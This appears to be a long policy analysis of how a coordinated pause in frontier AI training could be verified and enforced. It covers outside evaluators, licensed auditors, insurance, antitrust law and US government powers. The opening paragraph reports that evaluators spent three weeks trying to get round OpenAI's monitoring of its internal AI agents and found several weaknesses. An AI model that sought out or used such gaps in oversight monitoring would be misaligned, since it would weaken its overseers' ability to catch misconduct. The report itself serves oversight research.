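Invited evaluators are best suited to monitoring. Besides METR's work at Anthropic, one of its employees and one from Redwood Research, another safety organisation, spent three weeks trying to get round the system that watches OpenAI's internal AI agents. METR reports that they found several new weaknesses and learned that OpenAI wasn't monitoring its reinforcement learning runs when the test began. OpenAI now monitors these runs for its most capable models. An evaluator that can discover such a gap could probably tell whether a large declared training run had stopped.

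METR would have a harder time detecting undeclared work. It can inspect what Anthropic shows its own risk teams, but can't search for data centres that Anthropic hasn't told it about. Access also differs from lab to lab. Six people working at Anthropic are more likely to notice a breach than two people visiting OpenAI for three weeks, so Anthropic could fairly complain that it was more likely to be caught than OpenAI. A common pause would need roughly equal access at every lab, but each lab now negotiates its own terms.

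METR could help decide when a pause should start, but the November review shows that this is far from declaring one. The review said that Anthropic's models had plausibly crossed an early warning threshold. If a pause had depended on that threshold, somebody would have had to decide whether the models had actually crossed it, and Anthropic would have had a strong interest in the answer. Two evaluators could also test the same model and disagree about whether it had crossed the threshold. Irene Solaiman, Hugging Face's policy chief, told a conference in October that inconsistent methods make results hard to compare, and that the software around a model can let a weaker model outperform a stronger one.

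Evaluators disagree about whether they are ready to judge disputes and decide when a pause can end. Apollo Research's *Principles for Embedded Evaluations* (2026) proposes that developers make specific safety claims, which embedded evaluators then try to verify or disprove. Apollo, which also evaluates models, warns that this may achieve little if the findings have little influence on a lab's decisions. Cotra thinks the labs' current claims are too vague to verify, and would rather have evaluators investigate open questions and publish the evidence. Her objection is strongest for pacing and for deciding when safeguards are good enough to resume training, because there is no agreed measure of either. A claim that a lab has run no training above a set size since a certain date is much easier to verify. METR could give useful opinions on the harder questions, but a lab would currently be free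 to ignore them.

METR can penalize a lab only by publishing what it finds. That might be enough for labs that would rather have everyone pause than be in the lead, since they mainly need to know that their rivals have stopped. Anthropic's redactions wouldn't prevent METR from reporting whether the lab had paused, but the other labs would have to take METR's word for it. A lab that cared more about the lead would probably put up with a damaging report. It could also end METR's access before the report was finished, and rivals would learn only that something might be wrong.

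## Would licensed auditors or insurers be more independent?

Anthropic can make METR leave because METR has no legal right to be there. Some American lawmakers want to create such a right by licensing private bodies to check AI developers and requiring the largest developers to hire one. Their bills call these bodies independent verification organisations, or IVOs.

Under this model, the government decides what outcome it wants, such as an acceptable level of catastrophic risk, and private organisations applying for a licence propose how to test for it. Each developer then hires a licensed IVO, which inspects its models and safeguards, recommends corrections and reports what it finds. The government supervises the IVOs and can withdraw a licence from one that does poor work.

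The legal scholar Gillian Hadfield developed the idea of "regulatory markets", in which AI developers must buy oversight from licensed private regulators. The policy analyst Dean Ball proposed a voluntary version, "private governance". Under his plan, according to *Liability for Misuse of Models*, a developer that met a licensed body's standards would gain protection from lawsuits over its customers' misuse of its models. The nonprofit Fathom turned Ball's version into model legislation, according to the Institute for Law & AI's *Don't Let AI Developers Hire Their Own Referees*. Supporters argue that labs understand frontier AI better than officials do, and that competing verifiers could update their methods faster than legislators could rewrite laws.

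### Three versions of the law

Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, introduced the federal version, the *FRONTIER Act*, in July 2026. It would require an independent verification organization (IVO) only for "very large" developers, which have taken in more than $5 billion and spent at least $10 billion on AI development over three years. California's SB 813 would have protected developers from liability if they met the standards of a state-accredited private body. Connecticut has passed a law that sets up a small voluntary pilot.

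| | FRONTIER Act | California's SB 813 | Connecticut's pilot |
|---|---|---|---|
| Is it compulsory? | Yes, for the largest developers | No | No |
| Who chooses the auditor? | The developer | The developer | The developer, from up to five |
| Who pays? | Unspecified, but probably the developer | Typically the developer | Typically the developer |
| Who uses the findings? | The Commerce Department and the Attorney General; the public gets a redacted report | Courts deciding whether the shield applies | The state attorney general, through an annual report; courts in some private lawsuits |
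| Can a bad finding stop work? | Only if the Commerce Secretary issues an emergency order | No, the developer goes without the shield | No, the developer loses its verification |
| Status | In House committees in September 2026 | Failed in 2026 | Law; runs from July 2027 to June 2030 |

None of these schemes is operating yet. As of September 9, LegiScan's page for the *FRONTIER Act* (2026) listed no action since July 23, when the House sent the bill to two committees. If Congress passed it, the Commerce Department would have 180 days to write the licensing rules. Once the first suitable IVO got its licence, labs would have up to a year to hire one. The hiring deadline would therefore be at least about 18 months after the bill became law.

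Connecticut's pilot became law in spring 2026 as part of *An Act Concerning Online Safety* (Connecticut General Assembly, 2026). According to an official analysis for the Connecticut General Assembly (2026), each IVO would propose its own definition of acceptable risk for the state to approve. A developer sued for injury or property damage could use its verification as evidence, but not in a case brought by the state. This might encourage safer products, but it has little to do with a pause.

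The FRONTIER Act is the only one of the three that resembles a referee. An IVO under it would have a stronger position than METR has at Anthropic, because the lab would have to give it unredacted records and access to staff and systems. The IVO would send each report to the government and the lab at the same time, so the lab couldn't soften it first. Officials could also read what the lab cut from the public version and rule that it had cut too much.

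A rival would still find gaps. A lab that spent $20 billion on research but had hardly any revenue would not need an IVO. Each covered lab could hire a different IVO with its own methods, so OpenAI might face a stricter one than Anthropic. Fathom's *Independent Verification Goes Mainstream* concedes that a competitive market of IVOs suits voluntary checks better than compulsory ones.

### Who would hire a strict auditor?

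The Institute for Law & AI's main objection is that an independent verification organization (IVO) would rely on income from the companies it certified. If a lab can choose between a strict IVO and a lenient one, the strict one may lose the contract. Competition among IVOs, which is supposed to improve their methods, could then lead them to relax their standards.

The FRONTIER Act offers some protection against this. IVOs would have to show that they were independent of the AI industry and disclose their funding. They could also lose their licence if a model they had verified turned out not to be safe enough, unless they had warned about the problem and the lab had ignored them. But only a catastrophe might reveal an IVO's mistake about catastrophic risk. Even then, the bill would protect the IVO from lawsuits unless its wilful misconduct had caused death or serious injury.

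Perhaps nobody would take the job without some immunity, since one disaster could bankrupt any auditor. But the immunity weakens the claim by Fathom's chief executive, Andrew Freedman, that the verifiers would be "accountable for real-world outcomes". A lenient IVO would risk its licence and reputation, but it would collect fees in the meantime.

### An experiment with factory auditors

The best evidence on whether this conflict of interest matters comes from the Indian state of Gujarat. Since 1996, factories there with high pollution potential had been hiring private auditors to measure their emissions three times a year and report to the state regulator. Auditors needed certification every two years, could not audit the same plant for more than three years in a row, and could lose their certification for false reports. Yet plants were paying about 24,000 rupees for an audit, when a proper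 one at a typical textile plant cost about 40,000, so some auditors evidently weren't taking all the measurements.

Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2013), in *Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, worked with the regulator to test a different system on 473 plants over two years. They left 240 plants under the old rules and randomly chose 233 for a package of four changes:

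- The researchers assigned each plant an auditor at random, and the plant had to accept it.
- A central fund paid the auditor a flat 45,000 rupees, enough to do the work properly.
- Staff from engineering colleges made unannounced visits to repeat a random 20% of the readings, usually within a couple of weeks. The researchers called these visits back-checks.
- In the second year, auditors' pay depended on how closely their readings matched the back-checks. The most accurate half earned 52,500 rupees per audit, the next quarter 40,000 and the least accurate quarter 35,000, so the average stayed the same.

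Near the end, the researchers also rechecked some plants under the old rules, without warning the auditors that this might happen. The readings for particulates, a harmful air pollutant, show how the auditors had been cheating.

| Share of particulate readings just below the legal limit (75% to 100% of it) | Auditors' readings | Back-checks |
|---|---|---|
| Old system | 73% | 19% |
| New system | 39% | 14% |

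Under the old system, auditors reported that only 7% of plants exceeded the particulate limit, while the back-checks found that 59% did. Across all pollutants, 29% of the auditors' readings falsely showed compliance. The new system cut such false reports by about 80%, although the extra readings just below the limit suggest some auditors were still cheating.

Some firms worked under both systems at once, and they reported compliance 18 percentage points less often at the plants assigned to them than at the plants that had hired them. The improvement therefore didn't come from finding more honest auditors. Examining the character of the staff at METR or a future IVO may not settle the argument about either organization, because the same people may report differently when somebody else chooses and pays them.

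The plants' average emissions also fell, by 0.21 standard deviations, mostly because of cleaner waste water. But almost all of the reduction came from the dirtiest plants, and the share of readings within the legal limits hardly changed. Duflo and colleagues attribute this to the regulator's penalties. Plants that exceeded a limit by less than half got a closure warning or lost their utilities in under 10% of cases, compared with over 70% for plants at more than ten times the limit. Plants seem to have changed their behaviour in response to honest reports only where a serious penalty was likely.

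We can't tell from the experiment which of the four changes mattered most, because the plants got all four together. Paying auditors for accuracy probably helped, since reported pollution jumped when that pay began, but the researchers didn't randomize its timing. Two years was also too short to show whether auditors and back-checkers would eventually collude.

### Five labs instead of 473 factories

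Central payment would be the easiest part to copy, since Anthropic already favours a pooled fund or government money.

Random assignment would work less well for AI labs. Duflo and colleagues' experiment involved 42 audit firms in its first year. If only three organisations could inspect a frontier lab, each lab would soon know all of them, and the auditors' staff might hope to work at the lab. Assignment would still stop a lab from dismissing a strict auditor or choosing a lenient one. But the government might hesitate to revoke a bad auditor's licence if that left only two organisations to cover five labs. An AI auditor also needs time to learn how a lab works, and Duflo and colleagues suggest assignments of more than a year where such learning is costly.

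Back-checks would need the most redesign. The FRONTIER Act would require at least two reports a year per lab, so five labs would produce as few as ten, and a 20% sample would be two. Repeating part of every audit would make more sense. The bill would allow this, since Commerce could order an extra assessment to validate an IVO's findings. But the second team would need to have no close ties to the first, and there may not be enough experts for that.

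Gujarat's back-checkers also had something definite to measure. A second AI auditor could recount a lab's chips or re-run a sample of its recorded work, but two competent auditors might honestly disagree about whether the lab's safeguards are adequate. If their pay depended on matching each other, each might learn to give the answer it expected the other to give.

Paying auditors for accuracy has a further problem if breaches of a pause are rare, because an auditor who always reports "no breach" will nearly always be right. Duflo and colleagues mention a theoretical solution by the economist David Rahman, in which the employer secretly changes something and checks whether the monitor reports it. The body overseeing the auditors could ask a few people at a lab to start a harmless but forbidden training job, and see whether the auditor reported it. Rivals would need to know afterwards that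 the job was staged.

### Would an insurer be stricter?

The Institute for Law & AI would require developers to carry liability insurance instead of using licensed auditors. A lab would still choose and pay its insurer, but an insurer that underestimated the risk would lose its own money. The institute explains elsewhere that insurers also gain from making their customers safer, because lower risks mean lower premiums and fewer claims. Some car insurers monitor how their customers drive, and an AI insurer could similarly demand to monitor a lab's training.

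Insurance works well only for losses the insurer can pay. Suppose a lab has a 1% chance each year of causing a $5 billion loss and a 0.1% chance of causing a $1 trillion loss. The expected harm is $50 million plus $1 billion, or $1.05 billion a year. But an insurer with $10 billion of capital can pay at most $10 billion of the larger loss, so it expects claims of only $50 million plus $10 million, or $60 million a year. If it bases the premium on those claims, the lab pays for about 6% of the expected harm.

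If the lab halves the chance of the trillion-dollar disaster, expected harm falls by $500 million a year, but the insurer's expected claims fall by only $5 million. The insurer therefore has little reason to insist on the precautions that matter most. These numbers are invented, but any insurer faces the same problem when the possible loss is far larger than its capital.

Investors could provide more money to cover a catastrophe. AI Frontiers' *Making Extreme AI Risk Tradeable* proposes catastrophe bonds, whose buyers put money into a locked fund, earn regular payments from the developer, and lose the money if a defined disaster happens. Regulators could make a minimum amount of this cover a condition of a licence. The bonds would increase the amount of damage covered, though there would still be a limit, because bondholders can't lose more than they put in.

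Trout (2024) proposes that the government insure the largest risks directly and charge each developer according to its risk. Developers of models trained above a set level of compute would have to take part. Governments can absorb larger losses than any insurer, though Trout notes that they couldn't pay for an existential catastrophe either. They could still charge developers for that risk in advance, but a rival would then have to trust whoever set the price.

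Insurers would still need auditors to tell them what a lab was doing. CSIS's *The Insurance Industry’s Retreat from AI Threatens to Slow Innovation and Adoption* argues that insurers of businesses that use AI can't see which models those businesses use or whether the promised safeguards exist. An insurer of frontier labs would have similar trouble. Cyber insurance took about 20 years to mature, and cyber insurers never developed good ways to verify their customers' security. Explicit cover for AI is still rare, according to Insurance Business' *AI must be blocked until independently audited, says Anthropic chief*.

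The labs might watch each other instead. Oxford Law Blogs (2025) suggests making each AI company partly liable for its peers' catastrophic failures, which could lead them to set up a mutual insurer, as many large American law firms have done. If five labs shared every loss equally, the other four would bear 80% of the cost of a disaster at Anthropic. They would have good reason to inspect Anthropic, but Anthropic would have to show its work to its competitors or somebody acting for them. Anthropic would also bear only 20% of the cost, which could make it less careful if the others couldn't see enough.

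An insurer's interests also differ from a referee's, because a secret training run that never harms anyone produces no claim, even if it breaks a pause and lets the lab beat its rivals. Insurance could enforce a pause only if the law banned frontier development without cover and every policy lapsed when the lab broke the pause. Losing cover would then amount to an order to stop. But the insurer would lose a very large customer by cancelling, and the lab might find another insurer willing to accept its version of events.

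### What a rigorous audit would require

*Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, January 2026) sets out what a large group of researchers think auditors should be able to do. Its lead author is Miles Brundage of AVERI, the AI Verification and Evaluation Research Institute. The contributors include staff of evaluators such as METR and Apollo and of a company that insures AI, so some of their employers stand to gain if labs buy more audits. They still acknowledge that current methods fall well short of what they want.

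The paper defines four levels of assurance. Level 1 is the best of current practice, and the researchers recommend it as a starting point for frontier AI in general. At level 2, auditors see more private information, rely less on the company's own statements, and examine the whole company instead of a single system. The researchers recommend that the labs nearest the frontier reach this level soon. Levels 3 and 4 aren't yet feasible, and only at level 4 could auditors rule out significant deception by the company. A lab that pauses because an auditor says its rival has paused would want something close to level 4, at least for large training runs.

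Brundage and colleagues would give auditors access to information about model internals, training and the allocation of compute, and let them interview staff. They want waiting periods for people who move between labs and auditors, standard terms to stop labs shopping for lenient auditors, and urgent work on other ways to pay for audits. They also propose an "auditor of auditors" that could strip bad auditors of their accreditation. It would be modelled on the American body that oversees the accountants who audit public companies.

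An audit can also go out of date within days, so Brundage and colleagues want its conclusions to expire automatically when an important assumption no longer holds. This matters in a pause because, in Gan's model, a follower with as much compute as the leader catches up in 4.4 months, less than the six months the FRONTIER Act allows between regular reports. The IVO would assess the lab throughout, however, and would have to report within seven days if it decided an earlier favourable finding was no longer valid.

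### Can a bad audit stop a training run?

If an IVO decides that a lab's safeguards are inadequate but that no catastrophe is imminent, the FRONTIER Act gives the lab 14 days to describe what it has done or intends to do. The IVO then has seven days to say whether that is enough. The lab reports to Commerce within 30 days of receiving the assessment and can continue training throughout.

Even a lab with a poor plan might not be fined, because the bill doesn't list failing an assessment as a breach, although the licensing rules could make some corrections compulsory. The bill sets penalties of up to $1 million a day for breaches such as refusing the IVO access or misleading the government in this report. That is small for these companies. A lab that spends $10 billion over three years spends about $9 million a day, so refusing its IVO access would add up to about 11% to its costs until a court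 ordered it to grant access.

The IVO has a quicker route if it finds an imminent catastrophic risk. It must tell the Commerce Secretary within 72 hours, and the Secretary can suspend the model's development. Rep. Lori Trahan's office's *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026) explains that a provisional order would expire after 45 days and a final one after 90, unless the Secretary made a fresh finding. So the IVO supplies evidence, but a politician decides whether to stop development. Breaking a pause might not meet the threshold for suspension either, because a lab could secretly train a model that posed no immediate danger and still gain several months on rivals that had kept their word.

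The labs disagree about how much power an audit should have. In June, according to Fathom, Anthropic proposed that the government be able to block a model's release after a bad outside assessment, while OpenAI wanted the government to have only an advisory role and developers to hire their own auditors. Anthropic's proposal is stronger, but it would block releases, and a pause has to stop training.

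IVOs could monitor a pause without new powers if the government or the labs set a limit on training runs for them to check, and the public version of each report included whether the lab had complied. The labs could also promise one another to stop if an auditor reported a breach, but antitrust law might not allow competitors to agree to hold back their own products.

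## May rival labs lawfully agree to obey a common referee?

Section 1 of the Sherman Act, the American antitrust law of 1890, prohibits every contract, combination or conspiracy "in restraint of trade". Almost every contract restrains trade a little, so courts apply the ban only to unreasonable restraints. They judge most agreements between competitors under the rule of reason, weighing the harm to competition against the benefits. But they treat a few kinds of agreement as illegal "per se" and accept no justification for them, including agreements to fix prices or limit output.

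A joint pause looks like a limit on output. If five carmakers agreed to develop no new models for six months, they would save money and their customers would be left with older cars. Five labs that agreed to train no new models for six months would be doing much the same. Felstead (2026), in *Can Frontier AI Labs Lawfully Agree to Pause?*, warns that a court might therefore hold the pause illegal per se, without letting the labs argue that it made anyone safer.

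Felstead quotes the Supreme Court's remark in *NCAA v. Board of Regents* (1984) that courts ordinarily condemn output limits as illegal per se. The case is slightly more favorable to the labs than the remark, because the Court didn't apply the per se rule to the NCAA, the American college sports body. Teams can't have a league without agreeing on some things, so the Court weighed the NCAA's limits on televised football under the rule of reason, and struck them down. Labs could argue that safe frontier AI also requires some agreement among rivals, but they would still have to show that this particular agreement did more good than harm to competition.

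### Four ways to pause together

In the most developed plan for a joint pause, *Coordinated pausing* (Alaga and Schuett, 2023), a failed test starts the pause. Evaluators check each frontier model for dangerous abilities, such as helping to develop biological weapons. If a model fails, its developer stops training and deploying it, along with any similar models, and stops publishing related research. The other developers learn of the failure and do the same with their own similar models. The first developer then investigates and adds safeguards, perhaps with outside help. Work resumes when the model reaches a safety threshold, which might be stricter than the one that started the pause.

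Alaga and Schuett describe four versions, which differ mainly in who makes the labs comply. The antitrust ratings below follow Felstead's analysis.

| Version | Who checks and enforces | Enforcement | Antitrust risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| Voluntary pausing | Nobody, apart from whistleblowers and public pressure | Weak: each lab decides when to stop and restart | Low, because the labs have agreed nothing |
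| Pausing agreement | The labs watch each other, an arbitrator settles disputes, and the contract sets fines | Moderate: a lab can pay the fine and carry on | High: possibly illegal per se |
| Mutual auditor | One auditor tests every lab's models, announces failures and decides when work can resume | Moderate: better monitoring, but still only contracts behind it | Medium: easier to defend, but one lab's failure still stops another's work |
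| Legal requirement | A regulator that can investigate and fine | Strong, if the regulator uses its powers | Low, because the labs are obeying the law |

To keep voluntary pausing lawful, Alaga and Schuett suggest that labs make their commitments separately, without discussing them. They also suggest that a lab warning the others about a dangerous ability avoid saying whether it plans to pause. But that plan is what the other labs most need to know before they pause.

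A public evaluator might avoid this problem. If METR reported that Anthropic had stopped training, OpenAI could decide for itself to stop, and neither would have promised anything. Companies can generally react to a competitor's public behaviour without breaking the law. But a lab that preferred a solo lead to a joint pause could keep training, because nobody would have agreed to a penalty. There would also be some legal risk, because the Justice Department has taken an interest in services that pass information between competitors. In March 2026 it filed a statement in a case involving one such service and the turkey industry, according to Arnold & Porter's *Antitrust Agency Insights* (2026).

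Alaga and Schuett thought the mutual auditor especially promising, as a compromise between what would be useful and what labs might accept. They expected separate contracts with a third party to avoid the antitrust problem, but said they weren't antitrust experts. Felstead is less confident, and a 2015 precedent is discouraging. A federal appeals court upheld a ruling that Apple was liable for organising a price-fixing conspiracy among five book publishers, although each publisher had signed its own contract with Apple. A nonprofit evaluator acting as a similar go-between would have to consider whether it could be liable too before agreeing to trigger a lab's pause.

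### How enforcement helps to prove a conspiracy

Felstead mainly argues that whatever makes a pause enforceable also helps prove that competitors made an agreement. Suppose labs A and B sign a contract to stop training whenever either one's model fails a test. They promise to notify each other of failures, let a referee inspect their data centres, and each deposit $1 billion, which a lab would forfeit if it cheated.

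The signed contract proves that the agreement exists, so a customer who sues wouldn't have to search for a secret deal. The notices show when each lab stopped work because of the other, and the referee's reports confirm that both kept to the terms. The deposits show that each lab expected to be tempted to break them. Removing any of these features could weaken the customer's case, but it would also weaken the pause.

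Like a pause among labs, a cartel needs a way to detect and punish cheats, because a company that has agreed to restrict output gains by secretly selling more. The condition (p − q)L ≥ g applies to both. Antitrust law undermines cartels partly by making the penalty L hard to impose, because courts generally won't enforce an illegal agreement. If B broke the pause, it could argue that the contract was unlawful from the start and demand its deposit back. If B won, L would fall to roughly zero, and even perfect monitoring wouldn't deter B from cheating. European law creates the same problem because it voids agreements that restrict competition.

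No joint pause has taken place, but customers have already sued over an alleged slowdown. On September 18, six days after Amodei's essay, subscribers to Claude, ChatGPT, Grok and Gemini sued Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google. AP's *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement* (2026) reports their claim that the companies coordinated to slow AI development. They say they are paying for products that will improve more slowly than under full competition.

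*The Buist lawsuit credibly argues that AI-safety coordination could become an antitrust problem* (Hetzscholdt, 2026), a commentary written by ChatGPT, argues that the subscribers' case could plausibly survive long enough for them to demand internal documents. Under Supreme Court precedent, similar behaviour by competitors doesn't by itself prove an agreement. But the complaint also cites meetings and an alleged working group, and OpenAI's policy chief had said that three of the companies had been discussing safety coordination for weeks. The subscribers will have more trouble showing that such a recent agreement has already harmed them. Even if the working group discussed safety tests, it may not have agreed to slow anything down.

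OpenAI began its second pause two days after the suit. Because only one company made the decision, the pause raised little antitrust concern. If Anthropic had paused in the same week, the subscribers' lawyers would have had much better evidence of an agreement, even if the two labs had acted independently.

Losing such a case could be expensive, because successful private plaintiffs can collect three times their losses. Suppose a three-month pause made a subscription worth $2 a month less to each of 20 million people. Their losses would be $120 million and the damages $360 million, not counting any claims from businesses. A leading lab could afford that, but it could avoid it by refusing to join. Felstead thinks the prospect of years in court would deter a lab's lawyers even if the labs might eventually win.

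### Would safety be a defence?

In *National Society of Professional Engineers v. United States* (1978), the Supreme Court rejected a defence similar to the obvious one for labs accused of conspiracy, that they paused to prevent a catastrophe. The society's code of ethics prohibited members from bidding against each other on price, and the society argued that such competition would lead to cheap, careless engineering and endanger the public. The Court called this "nothing less than a frontal assault on the basic policy of the Sherman Act". It reasoned that Congress had decided in favour of competition, so companies couldn't defend an agreement by arguing that competition was bad for their industry.

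The case casts doubt on another of Alaga and Schuett's suggestions, that the Frontier Model Forum, the labs' industry body, could make pausing a condition of membership. They hoped this would avoid antitrust trouble, but the engineers' ban was also an association's rule for its members, and the court still struck it down.

Frontier AI is arguably different. Felstead notes that its risks are catastrophic and widespread, and that most of the people who bear them never bought anything from a lab. This only partly distinguishes AI from the engineers' case, since a collapsing bridge also kills people who didn't hire the designer. A better distinction may be how closely the restriction fits the danger. The engineers banned competitive bidding on simple and complicated projects alike. A pause that began with a failed test, covered only similar models and ended when those models were safe would be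 much narrower. A court might be more lenient towards such a pause, though Felstead doesn't count on that.

A pause that stops every lab on the same date is easy to check, but it would also stop labs whose models had passed every test, so it would be harder to defend as a safety measure. A pause triggered by test results is easier to defend but gives labs more to argue about. Alaga and Schuett also warn that a leading developer might dishonestly trigger a pause to delay its competitors, while a developer that was behind might want one to catch up. A judge who has seen other industries use safety as an excuse would probably take that risk seriously.

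Even the narrow version would have to overcome the Court's statement in the engineers' case that arguments for treating an industry differently should be made to Congress. A lab would take a large risk by signing an agreement to pause and hoping that a judge would make an exception.

### Guidance might not protect them

The Justice Department and the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) could reduce the uncertainty without a new law. They have withdrawn their 2000 guidelines on cooperation between competitors, and in July they were still working on an update, according to the U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *The Prompt* (2026). Felstead would like the new guidelines to explain when a pause could qualify for the rule of reason. A lab could also ask the Justice Department for a business review letter, in which the department states whether it currently intends to challenge a particular plan.

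In the U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *AI & Antitrust* (2026), a panel of unnamed antitrust experts mostly preferred guidance to an exemption. They were still asking for guidance when they published their answers on November 17, so the agencies had probably not issued any on AI pauses by then. One expert suggested that a standards body could deal with safety under existing law. The lawyer Miller, in *4 Paths To AI Safety Coordination Amid Antitrust Debate*, likewise argues that labs have more room to work together than the debate suggests. Both are probably right about shared tests and incident reports. Felstead (2025), in *Enabling Frontier Lab Collaboration to Mitigate AI Safety Risks*, worries that fear of the law may prevent even such useful cooperation, and guidance could reduce that fear.

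A promise to stop training is harder to protect. One of the Chamber's experts doubted that, given the engineers' case, the agencies could lawfully weigh safety against lost competition. Private plaintiffs and state attorneys general could still sue, whatever the federal agencies decided. The same expert liked guidance because the agencies can change it easily. That suits a fast-moving technology, but a lab halfway through a pause might worry that a new official would change the guidance too soon.

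### Is the call for an exemption a ruse?

An exemption from Congress could give the labs firmer protection. AI companies have approached Congress and federal regulators about a broad exemption that would cover a coordinated slowdown. The Trump administration dismissed the idea as "moat-digging", according to Law360's *Trump Admin Calls AI Giants' Exemption Bid 'Moat-Digging'*. The FTC's chairman, Andrew Ferguson, had already expressed suspicion three days after Amodei's essay. When companies ask for regulation and an antitrust exemption at the same time, he said, "all of my alarm bells go off". He said this was his personal opinion (Godoy, 2026, *FTC chair suspicious of calls for AI antitrust exemptions*), but his agency is one of the two that would have to write any guidance.

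*AI Safety Regulation Pushed by OpenAI and Anthropic* (Mills, 2026) reports that Senators Jim Banks, a Republican, and Adam Schiff, a Democrat, backed a narrower bill in July that would let labs share information about threats. *Senators sought to add AI antitrust exemption to defense bill* (Gold, 2026) reports that senators had also secured a narrow AI exemption in the annual defence policy bill at one point in 2026. Lawfare points to a model for such laws, the exemption companies already have for sharing cybersecurity information. But a law about sharing information would protect only part of Alaga and Schuett's scheme. OpenAI could tell Anthropic that a model had failed a test, but the two could still get into legal trouble for agreeing to pause.

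The law professor Zephyr Teachout opposes any special treatment for AI companies. In The Capitol Forum's *The AI Industry Wants Out of the Law* (2026), Teachout argues that companies can share safety information without colluding, and that an antitrust exemption would let the largest ones form a cartel. Liability now gives each company a reason to avoid dangerous products, because investors don't want to pay for the damage. A cartel could escape that pressure and gain political power. Teachout would rather strengthen private lawsuits and state enforcement, so that capturing one federal agency wouldn't be enough to escape the law.

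This is a good argument against a broad exemption, especially one that let labs discuss prices or release dates. It is weaker as an account of how competitors would stop a dangerous race. Labs that share information about a danger may race anyway, and liability, like insurance, is weaker when the losses are too large to pay. Labs would also hesitate to join a pause because the enforcers Teachout prefers could sue them for it.

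Hanley and Rao (2026), in *How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier*, call the request for an antitrust exemption "a ruse". They propose a structure for AI safety talks to use until Washington provides real leadership. They are right that labs can do a lot without an exemption, as Altman has acknowledged, but a binding pause does face a legal obstacle. Felstead, who does not want to free AI companies from antitrust law in general, still thinks Anthropic's lawyers would have good reason to advise against signing.

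A narrow exemption could meet some of the critics' concerns. It might cover only an agreement to stop training after a failed test, expire after 90 days, and require a referee that the labs didn't choose. Labs could still be banned from discussing prices, customers and release dates. The exemption might still favour the leading lab, as Ferguson fears, so Congress would have to look at which labs had passed the test and when.

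Felstead thinks the cleanest solution is a law requiring every frontier lab to stop when its models cross a set threshold, though he considers it the least likely in the near term. Labs that obeyed such a law wouldn't be conspiring, so most of the antitrust problem would disappear. They could also campaign for it together, because since 1961 the Supreme Court has generally protected competitors who jointly ask the government for a law, even one that would restrict competition. Anthropic and OpenAI may therefore face less legal risk if they ask Congress to make them both stop than if they agree between themselves to do so.

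## Can a government order and enforce a pause?

A government could make every frontier lab in its territory stop on the same day, with or without their agreement. The United States matters most because the leading Western labs belong to American companies. So far the Trump administration has asked those companies to supervise themselves.

It did so on September 29, 2026, in the White House Accord on Super Intelligence ("super intelligence" is the administration's name for all AI). Trump signed it with Sundar Pichai of Google, Dario Amodei of Anthropic, Mark Zuckerberg of Meta, Greg Brockman of OpenAI, Elon Musk, and Jensen Huang, who then ran Nvidia. Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, describes the four layers of control that each company should set up:

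1. Internal controls monitor models' abilities and alignment during training and deployment. They cover cyber, biological and chemical risks, and should stop models from hacking into other systems.
2. An internal team checks that these controls work and that somebody fixes any problems.
3. An independent outside auditor or evaluator assesses the controls.
4. An independent committee of the company's board oversees all this and receives the auditors' reports.

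The companies also agreed to meet regularly to develop safety standards. The Accord allows for later laws but creates no legal duties itself. Trump called it "morally binding". Amodei told reporters it was only "a start", while Trump's adviser David Sacks wrote that the companies were "accepting responsibility" (Basu, 2026, *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*).

The Accord had no deadlines until December 3, when officials met the six companies and the White House published some. Stan (2026), in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*, lists them:

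| Deadline | What each company has promised |
|---|---|
| December 31, 2026 | Form an internal safety team |
| December 31, 2026 | Hire an external auditor |
| December 31, 2026 | Announce a plan and timetable for technical safety controls |
| January 31, 2027 | Have minimum internal standards for those controls |
| January 31, 2027 | Aim to have an independent board committee meet to review compliance |

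The commitments are still voluntary, and Stan points out that the auditors have no deadline. They will also report to the board of the company they audit, so rivals may never see their findings. But the first layer covers training as well as release. If a law later limited training, the labs would at least have auditors who knew their systems.

The administration hasn't decided whether it wants such a law. In October Trump created the Super Intelligence Force, a task force under Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence. Ruberry (2026), in *Trump unveils AI task force*, reports that it has 120 days to set out AI's risks and opportunities and the federal government's responsibility for them. It adopted its charter on October 15, which puts the deadline in mid-February 2027. According to Gold (2026), in *White House’s AI task force gets to work*, the task force has asked the president's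 council of science and technology advisers to assess three areas of risk, including the control and accountability of models. Sacks co-chairs that council with Michael Kratsios, who directs the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy. The title of Deccan Chronicle's *White House AI Task Force Will Prevent 'Overregulation'* (2026) suggests that the administration expects the task force to limit regulation.

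### What can American agencies compel today?

The Center for AI Standards and Innovation, part of the Commerce Department, is the federal body that specialises in testing frontier models. It tests models that developers agree to share, but it can't demand access to a model or stop a lab from training one. In this respect, it has no more power than METR.

The FTC can demand evidence. In October it confirmed that it had subpoenaed Anthropic and OpenAI in a consumer protection investigation, CBS News reported. Axios reported later that month that the FTC was also demanding testimony from Anthropic executives. The FTC is using its power over unfair or deceptive business practices. It can ask a court to stop such a practice, but it usually can't fine a company for a first offence.

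This power might help to enforce a voluntary pause, but only against labs that had promised to pause. If a lab told the public that it had stopped training above some limit and then secretly carried on, the FTC could argue that the lab had deceived its customers. The FTC would have to show that the promise mattered to them, and the case would probably last longer than the training run.

California has a similar but weaker tool. Since January 2026, its law SB 53 has required large frontier developers to publish a safety framework and follow it, with fines of up to $1 million per violation. If a lab wrote a pause into its framework, the state could fine it for breaking the pause. But the lab could remove the commitment first, and a $1 million fine is tiny compared with the value of a lead over rivals.

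The AI Futures Project, the forecasting group whose estimates Gan used, thinks the federal government could go much further. Its *How to pace the US frontier* argues that Washington could require labs to slow down now, with little preparation. The argument is more convincing practically than legally, because the group concedes that some of its proposals may need Congress's approval, as might an agency with the power to compel audits.

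The nearest precedent is from 2023, when President Biden used the Defense Production Act, a law from the Korean War, to make companies report their largest training runs. Trump revoked Biden's order on his first day back in office. Ordering a company to stop a training run would also go much further than making it report one. A lab would almost certainly challenge an order to stop in court, and a judge might suspend the order during the case.

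### The European Commission's powers

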